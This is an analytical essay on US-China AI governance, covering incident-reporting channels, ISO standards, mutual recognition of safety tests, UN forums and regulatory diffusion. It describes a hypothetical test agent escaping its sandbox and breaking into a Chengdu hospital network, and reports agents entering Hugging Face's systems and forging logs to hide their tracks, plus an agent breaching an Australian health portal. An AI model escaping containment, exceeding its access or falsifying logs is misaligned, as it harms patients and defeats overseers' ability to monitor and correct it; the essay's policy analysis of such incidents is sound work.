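The channel would also have to handle both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, which Sisson treats separately. A government has good reason to report accidents. It will not report its own attacks, though it might warn of an attack by criminals in its territory.

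### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills overnight. A fault in the test system lets the agent reach the open internet. It finds a password belonging to a software supplier and uses it to enter a hospital network in Chengdu, in western China. The hospital's imaging and appointment systems stop working. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States.

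If all five parts work, the company notices the strange traffic, shuts down the agent and reports the incident to an American government office within an hour. It clearly meets the threshold because the agent has crossed a border and endangered patients. An American engineer calls her counterpart in Beijing and gives him the time of entry, the supplier's account and the addresses the agent used. She doesn't describe the model or its training. Chinese engineers close the account, compare her report with the hospital's logs and start restoring the systems. The leaders of both countries hear that it was an accident, and Chinese staff have checked the evidence.

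The main purpose of the call is to change what Beijing believes. Some invented numbers show how much it could do. Suppose Chinese officials at first put the chance of an accident at 30% and the chance of a deliberate attack at 70%. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents, but also after 20% of attacks, as cover. By Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a warning raises the chance of an accident to

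(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

An attacker would find it harder to fake a warning that contains details Beijing can check. If only 5% of attacks came with a convincing false warning, the chance that an incident with such a warning was an accident would rise to 87%. Protecting sensitive information matters because, without that protection, the sender will remove the details that make the warning believable.

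If no call comes, that is also evidence, and under the same assumptions it lowers the estimated chance of an accident from 30% to 10%. Yet Washington might be silent only because the company had not noticed the intrusion or was still consulting its lawyers. Without reliable reporting at home, a channel could make a crisis worse than having no channel, since officials in Beijing would take the silence as a sign of guilt. They would be less likely to make that mistake if they knew how little Washington hears from its companies. If they expected a warning after only 30% of accidents, silence would lower their estimate only to 27%. The two governments should therefore tell each other what their companies have to report, and how quickly, before the channel opens.

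The channel would help less if the agent ran on an open model. Suppose someone in a third country downloaded a Chinese model, used it to build an agent and lost control of the agent, which then broke into a hospital's network in Ohio. The Chinese developer would have no record of the agent and Beijing would have nothing to report, although American investigators might find that the agent ran on a Chinese model. Brookings lists how to treat open models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle.

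### Whether governance has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House, a London think tank, argued before the July attack that substantive, lasting AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. It gave several reasons. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. International institutions cannot enforce rules on either country, companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts.

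The intrusions of 2026 are a partial test. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and forged log entries to cover their tracks. Some time afterwards, the Australian government reported that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into an official portal for health data. These cases also contradict Bessent's claim that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models.

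Some things changed after July. In September the two governments promised in writing to set up a channel for incidents of roughly this kind. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but two months later he announced joint ones. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University cited the growing number of incidents and called for practical cooperation alongside competition.

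The United States and China still have not agreed to any binding limit on AI development or to inspections, and neither September text defines an incident. Trump still opposes international rules, and Bessent still says that the United States must stay ahead. Congress has not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement in warfare.

The timing makes it hard to attribute what changed to the intrusions. American officials were already exploring an emergency channel in May, and China announced the dialogue that month, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could still have hastened an agreement or shaped its terms. Between May and September, a general plan to talk became a written promise of an incident channel, and Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on the channel in the meetings before the summit. But the AI passages in the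 September texts mention neither Hugging Face nor Australia, and the leaders' schedule gave officials a deadline regardless of the intrusions.

The November guardrails have other possible causes. WGCU reports that growing technology outages in the United States had put Trump under pressure, which ended with him replacing the White House's cyber director. Voters in both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Nobody outside the two governments can separate these influences without records or testimony from the negotiators. The intrusions may well have helped, but the public evidence does not show that they caused either agreement.

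The events of May count somewhat against Chatham House's argument, because alarm about what a new model could do brought both governments back to the subject without any disaster. Chatham House could fairly answer that a dialogue and an unfinished channel are neither substantive nor durable, and the collapse of the Geneva talks supports that answer. But its argument is hard to test, because it defines the necessary crisis by its political consequences. If an accident led to no agreement, one could always say that the consequences had not been serious enough. A fairer test would set the standard in advance, for example an accident that killed people or shut down a national service. By that standard, the intrusions of 2026 were probably warnings rather than the necessary crisis, and the argument remains untested.

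The two reasons Chatham House gives for American and Chinese resistance apply to some agreements much more than others. An incident channel would not require China to show anyone its model weights, and American companies would have to do little more than report incidents promptly, so the two governments could set one up without a disaster to push them. A limit on training runs would need the kind of inspection that Chatham House thinks China cannot accept, and it would restrain American companies directly. The argument that agreement must wait for a crisis is therefore much stronger for such a limit.

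A crisis could also drive the two countries apart. Neither intrusion set Washington against Beijing, because Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital's systems in Chengdu, the two governments would be at odds within hours. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack before they could consider a safety rule, and they might retaliate first.

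## Cooperation without a single world regulator

No organisation has authority over advanced AI everywhere, and the two countries whose consent such a body would need most have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident. There is still a serious case for a central body. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), most of whose contributors work for Chinese institutions and companies, proposes a system centred on the United Nations, arguing that AI's dangers reach every country and that no country can contain them alone.

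Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, considers a single world regulator unrealistic for now, because governments that distrust one another would have to agree on the threats, adopt uniform standards and accept binding enforcement. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a less ambitious aim called regulatory interoperability, which means deliberate overlap and consistency between the rules of different jurisdictions. Governments can pursue it through technical standards, mutual recognition, universal forums or small coalitions. How much they need it depends on the consequences of having rules that don't match.

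### When incompatible standards are only a nuisance

The world never agreed on a standard for analogue colour television. The United States adopted NTSC in 1953. In the 1960s West German engineers developed PAL, French engineers developed SECAM, and European governments failed to agree on one. France had agreed with the Soviet Union to promote SECAM, so the split partly followed Cold War lines. Most of Western Europe chose PAL, while the Soviet Union and most of its allies chose SECAM. As a result, an ordinary East German colour set showed West German programmes in black and white.

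The split cost money because manufacturers had to build different sets for different markets, or more expensive sets that handled several systems, and broadcasters had to convert foreign programmes. But viewers could see at once when something was wrong, and nobody came to harm. Engineers could also build converters, because all three systems carried the same kind of picture.

A mismatch between safety tests is harder to notice and to repair. A model that has passed a weak test looks like one that has passed a strong test, and if it is dangerous, the damage may fall on a country whose own test it would have failed. Results from one test are also hard to convert into results from another. Suppose two institutes test whether a model can break into a computer network, and the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. One institute allows a single attempt and reports 10%. The other allows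 ten attempts, counts the model as successful if any of them works, and reports about 65% (1 − 0.9^10, if the attempts are independent). Both results are correct, but a government with a limit of 50% would permit the model on the first result and stop it on the second.

Countries can use different safety tests as long as they have a reliable way to compare them. Two methods can catch dangers that either would miss alone, but problems arise when a government relies on a foreign result without knowing what the test measured.

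### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, and it had 52 of them in 2022, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). ANSI, the American member, provides the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027.

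Other countries share the work of drafting. According to a list of officers from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a Chinese expert heads one of SC 42's five main working groups, and experts from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan head the others. British, French and Italian experts lead groups that SC 42 shares with other committees. The European Commission follows the work without a vote. American, Chinese and European experts write texts together in SC 42, unlike in Pax Silica or WAICO.

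A standard starts with a proposal from a member and goes through up to six stages, according to ISO:

| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | A majority, with at least five members offering experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Participating members comment on drafts | Consensus on the technical content |
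| Enquiry | All ISO members vote and comment for about three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no within two months | The same as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | |

Participating members are those that have committed to the committee's work. The experts in a working group act as individuals, not as national delegates. According to Standard Norge (2024), the Norwegian standards body, a text that passes the enquiry stage can now go straight to publication unless the committee's leaders want another vote.

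Neither the United States nor China has a veto. Suppose 48 national bodies vote at the enquiry stage and 36 of them are participating members. The text needs at least 24 of those 36 in favour and no more than 12 votes against, so 13 opponents can block it. A coalition as large as Pax Silica or WAICO could block a text if enough of its members belonged to ISO and voted together.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later. The standard came out on 18 December 2023, according to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a software vendor's guide. The process took just over four years, which would be too slow for a limit on compute but matters less for a standard on how an organisation runs its AI work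 rather than on what a model can do.

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to set up and keep improving a system for managing the AI it develops or uses. It selects the controls that apply to it from the standard's list, which has 38 by CyberSaint's count, and explains its selection. An outside body then audits the system. A companion standard covers how such bodies plan audits, how long audits should take and when to withdraw a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026).

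Certification shows that an auditor found a working management system in the part of an advanced-model developer that the certificate covers. This has some value because a company with clear responsibilities and good records is more likely to notice that one of its agents has escaped and to know whom to tell. Any incident channel depends on companies doing both.

Certification does not establish that a particular model is safe. ISO Quality Services (2026), a commercial certifier, states that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a standard for AI tools. A developer could assess the risk that its model helps a poisoner, record the assessment properly, judge the risk acceptable, release the model and keep its certificate. A foreign government worried about that model would need test results for the model itself, and new results each time the developer changed it. Some SC 42 projects come closer to this, including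 standards on benchmarks and on the robustness of neural networks, but they would go through the same slow stages and would still be voluntary.

### Mutual recognition

Governments that prefer to keep their own tests can agree to accept each other's. American and European regulators already do this with inspections of medicine factories. For AI, each government would first need a competent testing body and a clear statement of the danger its test is meant to detect. The two governments would then compare their tests, preferably on the same models, check each other's testing bodies and list the certificates they accept. A developer could then pass one test and sell in both markets. Each government would keep the right to suspend the arrangement.

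The difficult part is deciding when two different tests are equally good. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, written for the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, Turbov (2026) proposes "functional equivalence" as the measure. Governments should ask whether another country's mechanism gives the same protection as their own, even if it works differently. Turbov's project examined 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, covering a decade, and found that the bodies disagreed about methods but had similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and cooperation on security.

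Turbov's main example is transparency. The last column below adds gaps that the article does not discuss.

| Body | How it pursues transparency, in Turbov's account | What an affected person might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum | Officials review and authorise AI-assisted decisions | Notice that AI played a part |
| ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states | People learn when AI affects a decision about them | A way to have the decision changed |
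| African Union | Explanations have to make sense in the local context | Technical evidence that the explanation is correct |
| G20, a group of large economies | Members follow shared principles in their own ways | Any particular procedure |

Turbov concludes that all four systems let people examine, contest and correct what AI decides about them, but the descriptions don't support so strong a claim. Someone who learns that an algorithm rejected her loan, but has no one to appeal to, has less protection than someone who can appeal to an official with the power to reverse the decision. To show that the systems offer equivalent protection, researchers would have to follow actual decisions in each one and count how many errors people managed to correct.

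Turbov also thinks this convergence will last, because the bodies reached similar priorities separately, in response to shared problems, without having to negotiate them. But the bodies were not wholly separate, since many governments belong to several of them and, as Turbov notes, the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles. The shared priorities also include jobs, health and climate, on which rivals have little reason to disagree. The convergence is therefore weaker evidence that countries could accept each other's tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons.

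Accepting another country's safety certificates can let in more dangerous models if that country's test is weaker. Suppose country A's test catches 90% of dangerous models and country B's catches 60%. If A accepts B's certificates, developers can take B's test instead, and the share of dangerous models that reach A's market could rise from 10% to 40%. Even if both tests caught 90%, a developer that could take both and needed to pass only one would get a dangerous model through 19% of the time (1 − 0.9², if the tests' errors are independent). Governments could reduce this problem by making developers disclose failed tests.

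If bloc B's safety test is weak, bloc A can refuse to recognise its results. That protects A's buyers but not its hospitals or power grid, because a model released in B can still do damage in A. Refusal would be useful to A mainly as an incentive, because A could offer access to its market once B improves its test.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a system based on this incentive. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions (countries or other areas with their own laws) instead of firms or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each government had adopted and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse imports that involved AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where an international body audits how well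 governments oversee their own airlines.

One advantage of this design for distrustful states is that international inspectors would examine a national regulator's powers and records, which reveal much less than a developer's model weights. But a regulator with strong formal powers and good records could still favour a national champion. Applying the import ban to goods made with AI's help would be as impractical as the Montreal Protocol's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a government could move a forbidden project to its armed forces.

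### Forums that admit everyone

The United Nations has instead brought all its members together without asking them to accept any rule. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a political forum, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Fudan University (2026) describes the two as complementary, with the panel supplying a common factual basis and the forum providing a place to discuss policy.

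The UN selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. Its task is to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to present its findings at each session of the forum.

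The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its main warning is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The report also counts more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and finds that they are inconsistent and that hardly anyone has tested whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The panel has since begun publishing short briefs on particular subjects, and the United Nations expects a full report in 2027.

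*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chairs of the UN's AI panel declined to recommend policies because doing so would make its evidence political. But evidence is hard to separate from policy. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the panel also found that AI needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards, which is close to a recommendation. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is itself political. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that scientists need freedom from governments to be credible, but that governments will ignore an assessment that takes no account of politics.

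The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a political forum open to all 193 UN member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, researchers and campaign groups could also take part. The programme covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety and human rights. Tanner and colleagues note that in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments put building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups prioritised safety. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

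The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no agreement among states. The chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task because they must also hold talks at which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy that September. So far, the General Assembly has not provided for a third Dialogue, although the panel's mandate lasts three years.

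A forum that includes everyone can establish facts that no government can dismiss as a rival's propaganda. It also gives countries without an AI industry their main chance to speak. But any text that all members accept is likely to be vague, and the Dialogue has no way to enforce it.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have likewise gained participants while asking less of them. The fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary projects, many of them about spreading access. The summit gave more attention to development but set no limits on AI developers. Government testing institutes from ten members of an international network also planned to meet there to compare methods, and the network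 has since produced more specific guidance than either the summits or the Dialogue.

### Small coalitions that widen

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

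The new name leaves out "safety", and the work has become narrower. The members study how to test AI but do not say what result should stop a release. This probably makes it easier for the United States to stay. The American institute has said publicly that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

Members bring their own tests and experience, discuss where they agree, and publish the result for others to use. By February 2026 they had agreed that evaluators should state their aim in advance, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. They also agreed to the need for tests in several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute,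 lists the questions members had not settled, including how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

The network had completed its first guidance document by the time it met in Seoul in the summer of 2026. The document explains how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance out of a model, and keep settings and scoring comparable between tests, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Institutes that followed it would at least have to report whether a model had one attempt or ten. Canada's institute has recommended publishing methods in full but withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons.

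This goes some way towards the first of the four steps of agreement, shared test methods, but only among the members, which do not include China. A Chinese government research academy started its own international initiative on testing models in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, so two separate sets of tests could develop. Kenya belongs to organisations on both sides, as it has also signed the WAICO agreement.

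Mengesha proposes a different kind of small coalition, for responding to disasters. AI companies' safety policies cover how they will prevent harm, but rarely what they and others will do if prevention fails. In Mengesha's "Scenario Response Registry", an independent panel would write a set of plausible emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and similar services, and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and with what resources. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and organise drills.

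Comparing emergency plans could reveal conflicts between them. For example, a cloud company might plan to shut down a whole region of its service if an AI agent spreads through it, while a hospital plans to move its patient records to that region in the same emergency. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they would leave the hospital without records. Either organisation could discover this and change its plan without a foreign rival's consent.

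Mengesha also cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players paid into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players were unsure how much money was needed. Mengesha infers that AI companies and governments will also hold back if they don't know where the danger lies or how others will respond. The registry would address uncertainty about how others will respond, but would do little to show where the danger lies. Some organisations might also file impressive plans that they lack the means or intention to carry out. Mengesha suggests requiring bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act.

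A third kind of coalition would bring together middle powers, countries with considerable wealth or expertise that do not lead in AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that such countries had to act together. He added that Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between the great powers and the largest cloud companies. Members could pool computing power and testing staff, then require agreed tests for access to their combined market. A more ambitious proposal, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have them put growing pressure on the United States and China to accept limits.

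Some middle powers have more than markets to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, Japan makes chip equipment and South Korea makes advanced memory. If they withheld these exports together, neither superpower could easily keep expanding its computing power. But all three rely on the United States for defence and have joined Pax Silica, and American law already claims authority over some of what they export. They could use their position to ask for a seat in negotiations, but a threat to stop American developers wouldn't be very credible, because carrying it out would put their own security at risk.

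### The states that partial coordination leaves out

One objection to all these coalitions is that their members are not the countries that matter most. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, and no arrangement that includes both restricts what they build. Even if ten countries agreed on an excellent test, a developer elsewhere could still release a model without using the test.

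Mengesha replies that lasting arrangements often begin among a few participants and grow as trust does. Compatible procedures matter most, because they let others join later. Even before then, members benefit from knowing what to expect from one another, and starting now with an imperfect system lets them learn from practice.

The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both included rivals and spread widely, but each started with the countries that mattered most and gave outsiders strong reasons to join. An AI coalition without the United States or China would struggle to match either advantage.

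Whether a coalition needs every major country depends on its purpose. Countries can prepare for an escaped agent without knowing who built it, and helping hospitals recover quickly is useful even if China never takes part. Shared test methods also help a government decide which foreign models to allow in its public services. But a limit on development fails if one capable developer ignores it. Mengesha's argument is about responding to crises, where partial coordination is most useful, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a cap on training.

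Testing is also where a coalition could most easily bring in China. Chinese companies have published the weights of several capable models, so institutes in London, Singapore and Beijing could all test the same one without asking its developer for access. They could exchange scores and settings while keeping dangerous test questions private. If the London institute found that a model could break into a network and the Beijing institute found that it couldn't, engineers could trace the difference to the number of attempts, the language or the tools they had given it. The institutes would then know how to interpret each other's results before a dispute over a secret model made either side reluctant to explain its own. They could take anything they agreed on to SC 42, where American and Chinese experts already have seats.

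## How one region's AI rules spread to others

Countries can also end up with matching rules without negotiating, because one government copies another or because companies build one country's rules into products they sell abroad. This is called regulatory diffusion. The European Union influences other countries' AI rules mainly through its laws, China through the technology its companies supply, and the United States through the conditions it attaches to its exports.

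### Why governments copy one another

Policies diffuse when governments' decisions systematically depend on what other governments have already done. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) give this definition in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, which tries to explain why so many countries adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000.

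The rival explanation is that each government decided on its own. Many governments began writing AI rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they may have been reacting to the same technology rather than to one another. To show diffusion, researchers first have to show that conditions inside each country cannot explain when it acted. Then they have to work out which of four mechanisms was responsible:

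| Mechanism | Why a government adopts a rule | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state, or a body it influences, uses threats or rewards | The stronger state wanted the rule and had a way to press for it, and the countries that depend on it most were likeliest to adopt it |
| Competition | Its rivals for trade or investment have adopted the rule | The rule spreads among countries that sell similar goods or court the same investors |
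| Learning | Results elsewhere have changed its beliefs about what works | Adoption follows measurable success |
| Emulation | The rule has become what a respectable state is expected to have | Adoption follows expert networks or cultural ties, even where the government cannot carry the rule out |

Treaties that protect foreign investors are a good example of rules spreading through competition. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one after their main economic rivals had done so, while a shared language or colonial past made no difference. Emulation fits the spread of labour treaties better. Many developing countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending rose only in developed countries.

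Governments can learn the wrong lesson. When rich countries cut their public sectors in the 1980s and 1990s, governments noticed evidence that the cuts helped growth and largely ignored evidence that public spending helped it.

Coercion can be indirect. After the United States and Canada agreed on free trade, Mexico had little choice but to open its own economy, even though nobody had threatened it. Simmons and colleagues treat this as a soft form of coercion. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review, distinguishes coercion from the other three mechanisms because someone enforces the policy, while in the others, governments respond to each other's choices.

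### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for companies worldwide without asking other governments. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) divides it into two parts. In the de facto effect, companies that must follow EU rules in Europe decide to follow them elsewhere too. In the de jure effect, other governments write similar rules into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to face the same costs.

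The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, shows that the de facto effect can be partial. Facebook first moved the data of its non-European users out of the law's reach. It later offered users everywhere settings that complied with the GDPR, but did not make them the default outside Europe.

Governments may also copy EU law for convenience. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) points out that EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a ministry with few lawyers can adapt them. That would be learning or emulation. The de facto effect lies outside the theory of Simmons and colleagues, since companies change their behaviour before any foreign government does. Bradford denies that this effect is coercion, because the EU only sets the conditions for selling in its own market. But to an exporter that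 depends on European customers, it may feel much like the pressure Mexico faced.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that rival standards emerge when great powers disagree. Bradford replies that under the right conditions the stricter regulator's standards prevail anyway, because companies prefer to follow one set of rules. If this held for AI, rival blocs could end up with some common rules without having agreed on them.

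### The AI Act, condition by condition

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate it, the will to make strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that companies would rather not make in several versions. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, meets some of these conditions better than others. It bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, requires companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

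Multinational companies supply much of the EU's AI, and the size of the EU market gives them a reason to comply with its rules eventually, but not necessarily at once. A company can release software in Europe later than elsewhere, or leave out some features. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

The EU has been less able to regulate AI than its reputation suggests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It gave two reasons: European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards the rules depend on, and some member states had not appointed the national authorities they require. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus of 2026, postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated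 products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The delay also suggests that the will to regulate has weakened, although fines can still reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Bradford predicted that the strongest limits on the EU's regulatory power would come from within. She was thinking of resentment over the euro crisis, but European governments in 2025 worried more about falling behind in technology.

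The fourth condition mostly holds, because European customers stay where they are and the Act applies to products sold to them, wherever the developer is based. Compliance is also unlikely to make many products too expensive to sell there. The Commission estimated that the original proposal would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, though a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%.

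The fifth condition depends on the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns €8 million a year in Europe, complying there costs €1 million, and maintaining a separate version for other markets costs €2 million. If selling the European version elsewhere would lose the company €1.5 million in sales, it will sell that version everywhere, because that is less than the cost of a separate version. If the loss would be €3 million, it will make two versions. It will leave Europe only if compliance and the cheaper of these options together cost more than €8 million.

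AI rules are more likely to spread in practice if companies have to comply with them early in development. A company can easily limit a notice that users are talking to a machine to Europe, but it would have to train and maintain a second model to limit a change in the training data the same way.

### A forecast from 2022

The fullest prediction about the AI Act came two years before it became law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of it. By late 2026 their forecasts had fared as follows:

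| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Companies will follow EU rules abroad for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and some tools for managing workers | Untested, because most of the duties do not yet apply |
| The law may be extended to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built | Correct |
| Other countries, especially trading partners, will copy parts of the law | Partly correct |
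| China is more likely to copy it than the United States | Unclear, since China has mainly written separate rules for particular kinds of AI |
| The United States is unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU | Correct at the federal level |

Because of the postponement, the main forecast cannot be fairly tested before 2028. The delay may also have changed the outcome, because companies have less reason to redesign products for rules that are more than a year away and might be postponed again, and foreign governments cannot yet study the results. Even a strong effect would reach only a limited share of products, since high-risk products were expected to make up only 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

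In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The signatures show that access to the European market matters to these companies. They are weaker evidence that the EU changed what the companies do elsewhere, because several already had safety policies and the code drew on such policies.

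Siegmann and Anderljung also saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content outside Europe, because removing them could look dishonest. Such labels have spread, but not only because of the EU. China began to require labels on some synthetic content in January 2023, before the EU adopted its law, and the two governments may simply have reacted to the same deepfakes.

### The Beijing effect

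*The Beijing Effect*, by Erie and Streinz, describes how China's rules spread through the infrastructure its companies build abroad. Under the Digital Silk Road programme, they build cables, data centres and "safe city" surveillance systems in developing countries, and the equipment comes with technical standards and ways of handling data. This differs from the way Bradford describes rules spreading. For China's rules to spread that way, she argues, China would have to open its market further to foreign companies, and its consumers would probably have to become richer before they demanded European levels of protection.

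China advances this process by promoting its ideas in international bodies and helping its companies expand abroad. Other governments also contribute, because they need the infrastructure and like the idea of "data sovereignty", the principle that a state may control the data its people and companies produce. China applies this principle by requiring companies to store certain data inside the country.

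Erie and Streinz dispute the popular view that China exports a ready-made system of digital repression. They argue that there is no agreed "China model", that authoritarian states differ from one another, and that buyers choose what to borrow. Their interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020 support the last point. Pakistan's data rules resemble China's in putting national security above privacy, but its government did not simply copy Chinese law. Pakistan's security services may well have wanted such rules anyway.

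Erie and Streinz add that data sovereignty is largely an illusion for the buyers. A government that relies on Chinese companies for its networks has limited control over its data, and the Chinese Communist Party influences those companies to varying degrees.

Their theory concerns cables and data rather than AI models. The closest equivalent in AI is the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads of popular new models on Hugging Face in 2025, against 27.9% for American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model many times. But Microsoft researchers found that DeepSeek's free models had increased AI use across the developing world, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing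 nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as "unavoidable" in global competition.

These models can carry Chinese limits on speech because their developers train them to comply with China's content rules. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community by giving them the same request while changing the country. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse if the activity took place in China than in another country or a fictional one. They were also more likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even for peaceful events in support of the government.

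The difference appeared in open-weight models too, so a company in Lagos that runs a Chinese model on its own computers may import these limits without knowing it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "censorship leakage". According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 avoids sensitive subjects in several languages, and training smaller models on its answers makes them avoid those subjects too.

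In most everyday uses, however, customers would rarely notice the rules. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on financial questions and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08%). All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about subjects such as revenue growth at the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

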